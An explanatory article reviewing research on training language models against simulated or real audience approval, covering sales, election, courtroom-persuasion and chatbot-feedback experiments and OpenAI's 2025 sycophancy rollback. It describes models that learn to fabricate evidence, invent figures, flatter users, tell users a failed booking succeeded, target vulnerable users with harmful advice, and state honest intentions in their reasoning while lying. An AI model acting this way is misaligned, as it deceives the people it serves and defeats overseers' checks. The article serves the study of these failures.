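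The researchers also asked which wording best reports a significant, medium-sized effect from a study. ChatGPT-5 chose the flat statement "XYZ is an effective treatment" 52% of the time, compared with 6% of people. Most people preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", as DeepSeek did in 56% of its answers. So the tendency persisted, at least in ChatGPT-5. But the study can't show how often current models overstate what they summarise, because this question tested a choice of wording in a survey and newer models have since replaced both of these.

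### Models that spot spin and still repeat it

A faithful summary of a spun source will mislead too. Yun and colleagues gave Boutron's 30 pairs of abstracts to 22 language models and asked them the questions the clinicians had answered. Spin raised every model's estimate of the treatment's benefit by more than the 0.71 points it had added to the clinicians' ratings.

The models could often recognise spin when asked directly. On average they classified 67% of the abstracts correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 97%. But even models that were right more than 80% of the time rated the treatment higher when the abstract was spun. So a model that can detect spin in an announcement may not correct for it while doing another job, such as scoring how informative a draft is.

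Yun and colleagues then had the models rewrite the abstracts in plain language for the public. Three of the models rated the treatment between 2.5 and 4.3 points more beneficial when the summary came from a spun abstract. Those three were themselves susceptible to spin, so human readers might react less strongly. The researchers also found that prompts that draw attention to the spin can reduce its effect on a model's answers. All 22 models are now at least a generation old, but others can try these prompts on newer ones.

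## Experiments that trained models on simulated audiences

If misleading messages score better than accurate ones, a company that chooses messages by score will send more misleading ones. Since 2024, several groups of researchers have tested whether a model trained on an audience's reactions also learns to write more misleading messages. They used simulated people because collecting real reactions in every round of training would be expensive and might harm someone. They compared how often the model wrote false or manipulative statements before and after training.

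### Twenty simulated readers

The experiment closest to commercial message testing is in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025). The two Stanford researchers gave language models three tasks:

- writing sales pitches for electronic goods, based on Amazon product descriptions
- writing campaign statements for congressional candidates, based on their biographies
- writing social-media posts about news events, based on news articles.

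Each task had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing. The model had instructions to write a message that would win customers, votes or likes while staying faithful to the source.

El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with about 8 billion weights. Each model wrote two versions of every message. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people with different biographies, some of them film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each simulated person read both versions, commented on them and chose one. They saw only the two messages, so they couldn't check either against the source.

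The researchers compared two ways of learning from these choices. Rejection fine-tuning discards the version that lost the vote and trains the model to imitate the winner, including the reasoning it wrote beforehand. This is the process of picking the best draft and copying it, with two drafts instead of 20. Text feedback also trains the model to predict the 20 comments, which may show which parts of a pitch worked. It tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

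−log P(winning version) − Σ log P(comment *i*)

P is the probability the model assigns to a text, and the sum covers all 20 comments. The quantity shrinks as the model assigns higher probability to the winning version and the comments.

Each trained model then competed against its original version in front of the simulated audience. The table shows how far its win rate was above 50%, which would be a tie.

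| Task | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | +0.1 points | +0.5 | +6.3 | +5.9 |
| Elections | +2.4 | +3.0 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| Social media | +5.4 | +7.5 | +2.8 | +2.4 |

### What else changed

A larger model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for five kinds of problem. "Invented numbers" below are any figures that the source doesn't contain, which El and Zou call disinformation. "Populist wording" covers phrases such as "the system is broken", which need not be false. Percentages in brackets are relative changes.

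| Problem | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57.1%) | 1.27% (+39.6%) |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+5.7%) | 2.60% (+14.0%) |
| Elections: populist wording | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% (+12.5%) | 29.87% (+11.9%) |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% (+6.2%) | 24.97% (+8.5%) |
| Elections: invented numbers | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22.3%) | 7.23% (+26.8%) |
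| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26.2%) | 6.41% (+26.2%) |
| Social media: invented numbers | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139.2%) | 4.79% (+188.6%) |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−14.7%) | 5.53% (−28.9%) |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe acts | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% (+5.6%) | 1.86% (+16.3%) |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% (+26.5%) | 1.37% (+39.8%) |

Problems became more common in nine of the ten rows. The exception is Llama's social-media posts, which contained fewer invented numbers after training even though they won more votes.

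The relative figures make some small changes look dramatic. Qwen's 57% rise in misrepresentation was from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15, which could easily be chance, and it came with almost no gain in votes. Qwen's rise in invented numbers on social media, from about 17 posts to about 49, is too large to dismiss as chance. The standard deviations that El and Zou report don't help show whether a change is chance, because they come from running the checker three times and measure only its consistency.

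The paper's abstract also wrongly combines figures from different models or training methods. It reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the first figure is Llama's win-rate gain after rejection fine-tuning, and the second is Llama's change after text feedback. For elections, it combines a 4.9% gain by Llama with increases of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populism in Qwen. Only the social-media figures all come from the same model and method. The "increase in sales" is also based on the share of simulated choices between two pitches, not on actual purchases.

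El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people who had no biographies, only an age, a sex, levels of education and income, and an urban or rural home. The trained models won votes at least as easily as before, but problems increased in 13 of 20 comparisons, down from 18. Misrepresentation and populist wording increased every time. Invented numbers showed no change on average in campaign statements and increased in only one of four cases in social-media posts.

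### What won the extra votes

The false statements can't account for most of the gains. After training with text feedback, Llama's sales pitches won 5.9 percentage points more of the votes, but the share of pitches with misrepresentations rose by only 0.3 points. Even if every additional misleading pitch had won all its votes instead of half, the vote share would have risen by less than 0.2 points. By the same calculation, false statements in Qwen's social-media posts could account for at most 1.6 points of their 7.5-point gain.

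The rest may be due to livelier writing or to exaggeration too mild for the checker to count. One set of pitches, for a Garmin sports watch case, shows both mild and serious exaggeration. The original model's pitch did not mention the material. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch described the case as made of "high-quality materials", and after text feedback, it described the case as silicone. The product description does not mention silicone.

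The posts about a bombing in the Pakistani city of Quetta changed in a similar way. The original model gave no figures. The version trained by rejection fine-tuning correctly reported at least 78 deaths, while the one trained with text feedback reported 80. In both examples the messages became more specific before they became false. Simulated readers may have preferred concrete details, and a model that learns to include more of them will get some wrong.

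This explanation, which El and Zou did not test, would account for one odd result. Qwen's rate of invented numbers on social media almost tripled, but choosing the better of two drafts can at most double the share with a rare trait, and only if drafts with that trait always win. The counts are small enough for chance to have contributed, but the model may also have learned a broader habit than the one its readers rewarded.

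In a test with real people, 38 participants compared pitches from the original Llama model with pitches from the version trained on text feedback. They preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to its win rate with the simulated audience. The reported p-value of 0.00016 was calculated as if all 925 choices were independent, but they came from 38 people judging the same 49 pairs of pitches, so the true uncertainty is greater. At the rate the checker found, only one or two of the 49 trained pitches would contain a misrepresentation. The test therefore suggests that real people liked the new style, but it can't show that they liked or believed the falsehoods.

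### A prosecutor with a fixed list of evidence

It is hard to say exactly which claims in a sales pitch lack support. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by giving the model a numbered list of evidence, so anything else the model presents as evidence is a fabrication.

The researchers used persuasion games that *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) had created from real criminal trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A language model plays the prosecutor and presents three arguments of about 500 words each. After each argument, a simulated juror estimates the probability that the defendant is guilty.

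Wei and colleagues trained Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion weights on 1,121 trials and tested them on 100 others. A larger Qwen model played the juror. The reward was

final belief − starting belief + 0.1 × format score

where the format score only encouraged the model to lay out its answer correctly. This is an outcome-only reward in all but that small term. The training method, GRPO, compares several arguments about the same case and makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. The prosecutor's instructions included "Be honest about what you present", but nothing in the reward enforced this.

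When a juror's belief in guilt started at 10%, the 4-billion-weight model raised it by an average of 49 percentage points before training and 86 points after 100 training steps, to about 96%. The 8-billion-weight model's average increase grew from 37 points to 86. Meanwhile, fabrications rose from about one per game to more than six, or roughly one for every 250 words of argument.

In one trial, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained model began with real evidence, including a constable's testimony that he had found the clothes under a bed, and the juror's belief in their guilt rose to 45%. Before the second round, the model reasoned that it needed something to connect the men directly to the theft. It then presented a handwritten confession and a surveillance video from a public house, which showed the men entering a house at 8:17 p.m. Neither item was on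 the list of evidence, and the video could not have existed, because the trials in the collection took place between 1674 and 1913.

If one defendant in ten is guilty, as the juror's starting belief implies, the judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model would have ended with an average belief in guilt of 10%, not 96%. But the simulated juror was instructed to trust the prosecutor's evidence, and was told that the prosecutor might reveal only part of it but that whatever he did reveal "is always true".

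The trained models also made substantially more false claims in two tasks outside their training. In one, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house, and in the other, a nutritionist advises a patient who wants more energy. The 8-billion-parameter model more than doubled its number of false claims.

### Scepticism without a way to check

Wei and colleagues also trained prosecutors against a neutral juror, who started at 50%. By the end of training, 73% of those games contained at least one fabrication, compared with nearly all the games against the juror who started at 10%.

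The instructions for the more sceptical juror required "overwhelming, decisive, corroborated evidence". Most real cases contain no such evidence, but a model can invent a confession in any of them. A sceptical audience may therefore not keep senders honest if it can't check their claims. Buyers who doubt a seller can count the apples in his box, but the juror could only ask for better evidence and believe what came back. If the company in the breach case tuned its announcement to sceptical customers who couldn't check anything, the winning draft might cite an independent audit that never took place.

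To find out which techniques the reward favoured, the researchers analysed 8,800 sets of arguments. An AI auditor recorded which of 42 persuasion strategies each one used. Wei and colleagues class 11 of these as misaligned, either because they distort the facts or because they coerce the listener. The main ones are:

- **False information:** presenting evidence that isn't on the list.
- **Misrepresentation:** distorting an item that is on the list, for instance by turning a possible sighting into a definite one.
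- **Belief coercion:** telling the juror what to conclude, for instance that the probability of guilt is now over 90%.

A simple comparison of arguments with and without fabrication could mislead, because prosecutors might fabricate mostly in weak cases. Wei and colleagues therefore removed the average effect of each case, and of each combination of model and instructions, from both the juror's final belief and the use of each strategy. They then measured the correlation between what was left:

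r = Corr(adjusted use of the strategy, adjusted final belief)

A positive value means that when the prosecutor used the strategy, jurors ended up surer of guilt than expected from the case and the prompt.

All three strategies listed above were among those most strongly correlated with larger changes in belief, and training increased them the most. Some legitimate strategies, including logical appeal, also went with larger changes in belief. The reward favoured any method that worked, honest or not, but inventions, unlike logical appeals, don't depend on the facts of the case.

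These are correlations, so an argument that contains a fabrication may also persuade for other reasons, such as a more confident tone. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, the earlier study that built the Old Bailey games, also trained prosecutors. It attributes their gains to better presentation, such as stressing causal links, anticipating counterarguments and using weak evidence more carefully. Training for persuasion can therefore teach legitimate skills as well as fabrication, perhaps to the same model.

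### Whether the model recognises its inventions

When a model fabricates evidence, Wei and colleagues call it deception if the model recognizes that the claim is unsupported and makes it anyway, and hallucination if it does not recognize this. To tell the two apart, they showed models fabricated claims from different stages of training and asked whether each claim was true.

One of the model's claims came from the trial of Francis Smith, who killed Thomas Millwood in 1804 while rumours of a ghost were frightening people in Hammersmith. The claim was that no one reported seeing a phantom that night, which the evidence did not establish. The researchers asked the model about such claims in two ways. In the direct version, they gave it only the case and the evidence. In the other, they gave it the trial up to the moment before the fabrication, when the judge interrupted with a question that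 the model had to answer truthfully.

The tests gave three results:

- Fabrications from later in training were easier to spot, so they had become more blatant.
- Given the same fabrications, models from later in training accepted more of them as true.
- Models made more mistakes when they were playing the prosecutor than when they answered the direct question.

Wei and colleagues conclude that some of the fabrication is hallucination. The models' in-role answers are weak evidence for this, since a model trained to win convictions might keep lying when the judge asks. But the models also got worse at answering the direct question, when they had no case to win. Liang and colleagues found little of this decline in models trained for user satisfaction.

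If training makes a model worse at recognising its own inventions, a company can't rely on the same model to check its drafts.

### Telling some users what they want to hear

Most companies vary their messages by customer, and an earlier experiment shows how training can hide misleading messages by directing them at the part of the audience that is easiest to mislead. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In each round, they collected ratings of the latest version and retrained it on them, much as a live system would.

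In one task, the model helped users book tickets, but the booking tool returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give bad ratings if the model mentioned it, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. The breach announcement creates a similar incentive to mislead, because customers can't see that the system is unrepaired.

In another task, simulated users told the model about problems such as a temptation to take drugs. At first, all the users liked replies that encouraged the harmful behaviour, and the model learned to write such replies. Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of users respond this way. The model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and encouraged only them, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice.

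The descriptions made this fairly easy, because they portrayed the vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. But the researchers report that the model still learned to target these users when the descriptions didn't call them gullible. A company's customer records may contain similar clues, such as who opens every email and who has complained before.

An average over the whole audience can hide this kind of harm. If 2% of users get harmful replies, someone who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of finding none. Standard tests for toxicity and for agreement with users' mistakes also failed to distinguish this model from the original.

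### Rules, examples, filters and penalties

Wei and colleagues tried several ways to keep the prosecutor honest. One was a set of written rules that defined all 42 strategies and forbade the 11 misaligned ones. Another was to train the model, before RL began, on 614 sets of clean arguments written either by the model itself or by GPT-5.4-mini. The table shows how each safeguard changed the number of misaligned strategies per game. All except detection training include the written rules.

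| Safeguard | When measured | 4-billion-weight model | 8-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | Before RL | −6.2% | −13.8% |
| Rules and the model's own clean examples | Before RL | −19.2% | −27.2% |
| Rules and clean examples from GPT-5.4-mini | Before RL | −45.1% | −16.4% |
| Rules and a penalty | After 200 steps of RL | −56.7% | −55.3% |
| Rules, GPT-5.4-mini examples and a penalty | After 200 steps of RL | −72.1% | −60.5% |
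| Training to detect fabrications | After 100 steps of RL | Almost no change | Almost no change |

Rules and examples helped at first, but their effect faded once the model trained on the outcome-only reward. Models that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini's examples kept some of their advantage but also drifted back towards misaligned strategies.

An instruction may achieve little. In an assault case from 1849, one model playing the prosecutor had been given the written rules. While preparing its third argument, it listed the forbidden strategies it would avoid, including false claims. It then presented a letter, supposedly by the victim's secretary, that was not on the evidence list. It said the letter proved that the defendant had threatened the victim, but in the text the model made up, the threat was addressed to the defendant. A reviewer who read only the reasoning would have seen a promise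 to follow the rules. Similarly, Williams and colleagues found that their model's reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

The penalty changed the reward itself. It subtracted 0.3 for every misaligned strategy that the auditor found in a game:

reward = final belief − starting belief + 0.1 × format score − 0.3 × number of misaligned strategies

Adding rules and a penalty cut misaligned strategies by more than half, but it also limited how persuasive the models became. The change in the juror's belief improved by 27.3% for the smaller model and 26.0% for the larger one, compared with about 76% and 132% under outcome-only training, though the starting points differed slightly. Adding clean examples from GPT-5.4-mini raised the gains under the penalty to 31.0% and 48.5%. According to Wei and colleagues, these models balanced persuasion and honesty about as well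 as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5.

The penalty worked better against coercion than against distortion. One possible reason, which the researchers did not test, is that the formula applies the penalty once for each kind of strategy in a game, however often the model uses it, so a second fabrication adds no further penalty. A single fabrication can also raise the model's score despite the penalty. If an invented confession raises the juror's belief from 0.45 to 0.90, the model gains 0.45 and loses 0.3.

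Avoiding all 11 strategies doesn't make an argument balanced, either. In the stolen clothes case, a prosecutor trained with the penalty invented no confession or video. It still raised the juror's belief to 82% by the second round, which shows that the fabrications weren't necessary. But in those two rounds it never mentioned one item on the evidence list, the testimony of a defendant's wife that she had put the bag on her own bed. The 11 misaligned strategies don't include omission, and the legitimate ones include framing, which means presenting information to emphasise its good or bad side. A breach announcement that left out the stolen addresses could therefore pass this audit.

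Teaching the model to detect fabrications did not help much. Wei and colleagues trained it to classify true and false claims matched for length and style, so that it couldn't rely on superficial clues. It became almost perfect at the task but used misaligned strategies about as often as before. Models trained with the penalty misled less without getting much better at detection. Yun and colleagues found a similar gap between detecting spin in medical abstracts and resisting it.

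A company might instead remove bad examples before the model learns from them. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations. This often reduced harmful behaviour, but in the booking task the model switched from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded to talking users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter had trouble detecting this subtler tactic as harmful.

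Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to help, even when it made up 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, so a company relying on those tests could have concluded that the safeguard was working.

AI providers can also refuse to train a model for a risky purpose. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on the election task, OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected the job, but it accepted the sales and social-media tasks, which used the same method.

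### How much simulated audiences can show

The same problem appeared with different tasks, models and training methods, so one faulty set-up is unlikely to have caused it. It can even arise without retraining. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) summarises an experiment in which AI agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions after thinking about the results. The agents began to misrepresent their abilities, and won more contracts by doing so. According to *Evolving Deception* (2026), they were not prompted to deceive, but the simulation may not capture the long-term harm of a bad reputation.

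The most important weakness these studies share is that their audiences had no way to check facts. The readers in *Moloch's Bargain* never saw the sources, the juror was told to trust the evidence, and the booking customers couldn't see the error. The models therefore faced no penalty for false statements. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrications. The results probably exaggerate the danger for claims that people can check quickly, such as a price, but they are a better guide to claims that people can't check, such as what a company has repaired.

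AI audiences may also be persuaded by different things than people are. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' judgements of arguments with records of what had persuaded real people, and found only slight agreement. The models gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility and to staying on topic, and less to novelty and emotion. A simulated juror might therefore be easier than a real one to sway with an invented expert or document. The title of a paper by Bozdag, Acikgoz and colleagues, *Learning to Persuade Exposes How Easily LLMs Abandon Correct Beliefs* (2026), describes a related weakness. If an AI audience gives up true beliefs more easily than people do, training on it will overstate how well false claims work on people.

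More careful simulation may reduce this problem. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* used past verdicts to estimate how strongly Old Bailey judges responded to evidence, then put those estimates into the model's prompt. This matched the real verdicts better than giving the model a persona did. But only experiments with people can show whether the same training would mislead them. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, tested models on almost 77,000 people.

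AI models also did most of the judging. Wei and colleagues used the same Qwen model as the juror, as the auditor that set the penalty and as the auditor that measured the result. If a prosecutor learned to mislead in ways this model doesn't notice, neither the penalty nor the final score would reflect it. To test the auditor, the researchers had people review its verdicts on 30 sets of arguments, some from models trained with the penalty. The reviewers agreed with the auditor 95% of the time. The trends also held when DeepSeek-V4-Flash replaced Qwen as the juror. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) has a similar set-up, with a 4-billion-parameter persuader and copies of one 14-billion-parameter model as its audience and judge.

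The accuracy of the checker in *Moloch's Bargain* matters even more because the problems it counted were rare. Human reviewers agreed with it on 18 of 20 messages for each of four problems and on 16 of 20 for the fifth, unsafe encouragement. In the sales sample, it flagged none of the ten clean pitches. But ten pitches are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 1%, which would be as high as Qwen's rate of misrepresentation before training.

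The models in these experiments were small, with 4 to 27 billion weights. Williams and colleagues found the same harmful behaviours in Google's 27-billion-weight Gemma-2, and a 14-billion-weight prosecutor model behaved much like the smaller ones. The strongest models today might fabricate less under this training, because they can make better use of true material, or they might mislead in ways that are harder to detect. Size alone doesn't prevent the problem. Wei and colleagues cite a test by Andon Labs in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, running a simulated business, used misaligned strategies to get better prices from its suppliers.

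## Evidence from real people and deployed systems

Training on simulated audiences made several models less truthful, but simulated readers may reward things that real people would not. Testing whether this also happens with real people requires measuring both how much a message persuades them and how much of it is true. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured both for political conversations with chatbots.

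### Persuasion and accuracy in the same conversations

In the three experiments, 42,357 UK adults took part a total of 76,977 times. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a language model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and the persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 political issues.

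The loop is very fast in a chat, because the model sees each person's reaction before it writes the next message. A fixed 200-word message from GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by 2.9 points more. Giving a model information about the person added only 0.4 points on average.

To measure accuracy, the researchers used GPT-4o to pick out 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate. On a sample of 198 messages, these scores correlated strongly (0.84) with those of two professional fact-checkers. By this measure, 81% of all claims were accurate.

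The study checked claims one at a time, so the check would miss most spin. Its main outcome was agreement with a policy, so it measured the accuracy of what the models wrote but not of what people believed afterwards.

### Choosing the best of 12 replies

Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how far the person's opinion would move. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies in the second experiment and 20 in the third, and the person saw only the one the reward model scored highest. The chatbot itself did not change. This is the same kind of selection as in the invented breach announcement, but with a score based on real people's reactions.

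The researchers tried this on two open models, the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. It raised their persuasive effect by 2.32 points from an average of 7.3, about a third, and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Neither change is likely to be due to chance.

The drift appeared with real people, but it was small. In the invented example, choosing the best of 20 drafts nearly doubled the share of overstated ones. Here, either inaccurate replies had only a slight advantage, or the reward model predicted people's reactions too poorly for selection to exploit a larger one. Choosing replies also helped commercial models such as GPT-4o less, adding 0.63 points on average to a base of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' possible replies may have been too alike for the choice to matter much.

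The table compares this method with three other changes.

| Change | Persuasive effect (points) | Share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best of 12 replies (open models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Training on successful dialogues (open models) | +0.26, could be chance | +4.89 |
| Using GPT-4o's March 2025 version instead of its August 2024 version | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Telling the larger Llama model to fabricate | −0.73, could be chance | −2.51 |

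In the second row, the researchers trained the open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive dialogues from the first experiment. The models became more accurate without becoming noticeably more persuasive. In the invented example, by contrast, a model that copies the winners misleads more in every round. Many of the dialogues came from GPT-4o, so the open models may have been copying a more accurate model, though the researchers did not test this explanation. The open models also went through only one round of imitation.

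### More facts, and more false ones

Accuracy fell most when the researchers told the models to use facts. They tested eight sets of instructions, including ones to tell stories or appeal to the person's moral values. The models were most persuasive when told to present plenty of facts and evidence, shifting people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when simply told to be persuasive.

When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims only 62% of the time, compared with 78% under the other instructions. It also made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, so people heard roughly twice as many true claims and four times as many false ones. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell too, from 70% to 56% in one experiment and 82% to 72% in another.

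Hackenburg and colleagues then estimated what would happen if a campaign combined everything that worked. They used a statistical model to predict which combinations of chatbot, instructions and training would persuade best, and examined the 500 conversations with the highest predicted persuasiveness.

| | Most persuasive conversations | Average conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect | 15.9 points | 9.4 points |
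| Checkable claims | 22.5 | 5.6 |
| Inaccurate claims | 30.0% | 16.0% |

These figures are from the version accepted by *Science*. In the earlier preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that 29.7% of claims were inaccurate.

### Cause or by-product

Persuasion and inaccuracy often rose together, but that doesn't show that the false claims persuaded people. Both could result from something else, such as making a large number of claims.

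The last row of the first table comes from a direct test in which the researchers told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information. This didn't make the model more persuasive, though it should have if falsehoods persuade better than facts. However, the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test can't show what would happen if a chatbot invented most of its evidence.

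The researchers also compared all the conditions in their experiments using this formula:

average change of opinion = a + b × (all claims) + c × (inaccurate claims)

In this formula, a true claim adds b points and a false one adds b + c. If false claims were more persuasive than true ones, c would be positive. It was not significantly above zero in any of the experiments.

If c is zero, a false claim persuades people exactly as well as a true one, so the false claims could still have had an effect. Across the different instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The most persuasive conversations contained nearly seven inaccurate claims each, so these might account for about 2 of the 15.9 points. A chatbot would lose those 2 points if it dropped the inaccurate claims, but not if it replaced them with true ones. This estimate is rough because the 0.3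 points is a correlation and later claims may add less than earlier ones.

Other results suggest that a model can persuade well without being inaccurate. When the researchers gave open models of different sizes the same training, the larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate. Inaccuracy may rise with the number of claims because a model that has to produce 25 facts about one policy runs out of facts it can state reliably, although the researchers did not test this.

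### What people notice

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with newer models, supports the idea that people respond to the number of claims. It compared AI models with human persuaders, including debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions. The AI models were more persuasive than all of them, even after the debaters had practised against the AI.

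The advantage disappeared when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and as slowly as the debaters. This cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Because message length and speed also changed, the drop in claims may not be the whole explanation.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75%. If people had responded only to the accurate claims, the second figure should have been higher than the first. People also barely noticed inaccuracy. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up" was 0.05. They felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

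An audience like this gives a system no incentive to favor or avoid falsehoods. A system that learns only from the audience's reactions will tend to make more claims, and how many of them are true will depend on the model and its instructions.

True claims are sometimes more persuasive than false ones. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes experiments in which people answered questions and then talked to a human or AI persuader, who argued for either the right answer or the wrong one. Human persuaders were significantly more successful with true claims than with false ones. AI persuaders showed a difference in the same direction, but it was less certain (p = 0.06). By design, people began with half of their answers right. After the conversations, they had 69% right in the opening trials and 61% in the final ones, so on balance the conversations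 improved their beliefs. People may find it harder to judge claims about a policy or a company's computer systems than to answer these questions, which had right answers.

A persuader can also avoid falsehoods only if enough true information supports its position. Mainstream political positions usually have that support, but conspiracy theories don't. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that telling a model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, largely because it often argued against them instead. The company in the breach case would have the same difficulty convincing customers that it had repaired everything, because no accurate fact supports that claim.

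### Why simulated jurors rewarded fabrication

The simulated jurors in the Old Bailey games strongly rewarded fabrication, while the people in the political experiments did not. This may have more to do with differences between the tasks than with people being harder to fool, since the people in the 2026 study barely noticed inaccurate claims.

Once the prosecutor had used the best items on its evidence list, it could strengthen its case only by presenting them better or by inventing evidence. A chatbot arguing about housing or taxes can draw on thousands of true facts, so it rarely needs to invent one.

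A made-up confession is also a stronger invention than a wrong figure about waiting times. The confession could settle a trial, but the wrong figure supports an argument about as well as the right one would. The juror was also told to trust the evidence, while a person might well ask where a confession that appeared halfway through the trial had come from.

The training differed too. The prosecutor model's weights changed over 100 or more steps of RL, and each step could make fabrication more common. Hackenburg and colleagues used a reward model to choose among 12 replies from a chatbot that was not learning from those choices, so they could select an invented confession only if one of the 12 replies already contained it.

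A breach announcement is more like the trial than the political conversation. The company has four facts, two or three of them bad news, and a false sentence about repairs would reassure customers more than any true one. The finding that people did not reward falsehood in political arguments is therefore weak evidence that the company's own tuning is safe.

### When ChatGPT learned from thumbs-up ratings

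In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, having trained the model partly on users' approval. ChatGPT then had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published a week after the update, gives a fuller account of what happened.

OpenAI trains its chat models using reinforcement learning with several rewards, including ones for correctness, helpfulness and safety. For this update, it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

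OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that each looked good alone had together weakened the main reward that kept sycophancy in check. It said that user ratings can favour agreeable answers and had probably made the problem worse. The episode doesn't show the effect of training on approval alone, because OpenAI changed other things at the same time, including how the model used its memory of past chats.

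OpenAI had tested the model before releasing it to everyone:

- Its automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests it required before launch tracked sycophancy.
- In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the experts' doubts, a decision it later called wrong. The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences between answers. A model that training has made too agreeable will score better on measures like these.

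The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It could act this quickly partly because users could see the flattery. Customers who read a misleading breach announcement would not warn the company that issued it, because they would not know it was misleading.

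OpenAI then said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems such as deception and hallucination as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers and to let some users try new models early. Its account did not say it would stop using thumbs-up ratings, which it described as often useful. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought that using them at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI made these commitments within days of the rollback, before anyone could tell whether they would work.

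### The accuracy record of deployed systems

OpenAI didn't report in its account how many more false statements the updated model made, or how often it agreed with users who were wrong. In its study of AdLlama, Meta, like OpenAI, reported what its audience liked but not whether that audience was misled.

In an outside test of a deployed model, Hackenburg and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-4o and found that something in OpenAI's further training made it more persuasive and much less accurate in political arguments. The details of that training are not public, so the comparison can't show whether user approval played a part. The researchers also instructed the models to persuade, which ChatGPT users don't normally do.

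Models may argue persuasively even without such instructions. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) tested five models with simulated users who asked everyday questions taken from Reddit. An AI annotator found at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies, compared with 63% of popular human comments on the same posts. The list of techniques includes logical argument and encouragement, so many of these replies may have been harmless. The study did not check whether the claims were true.

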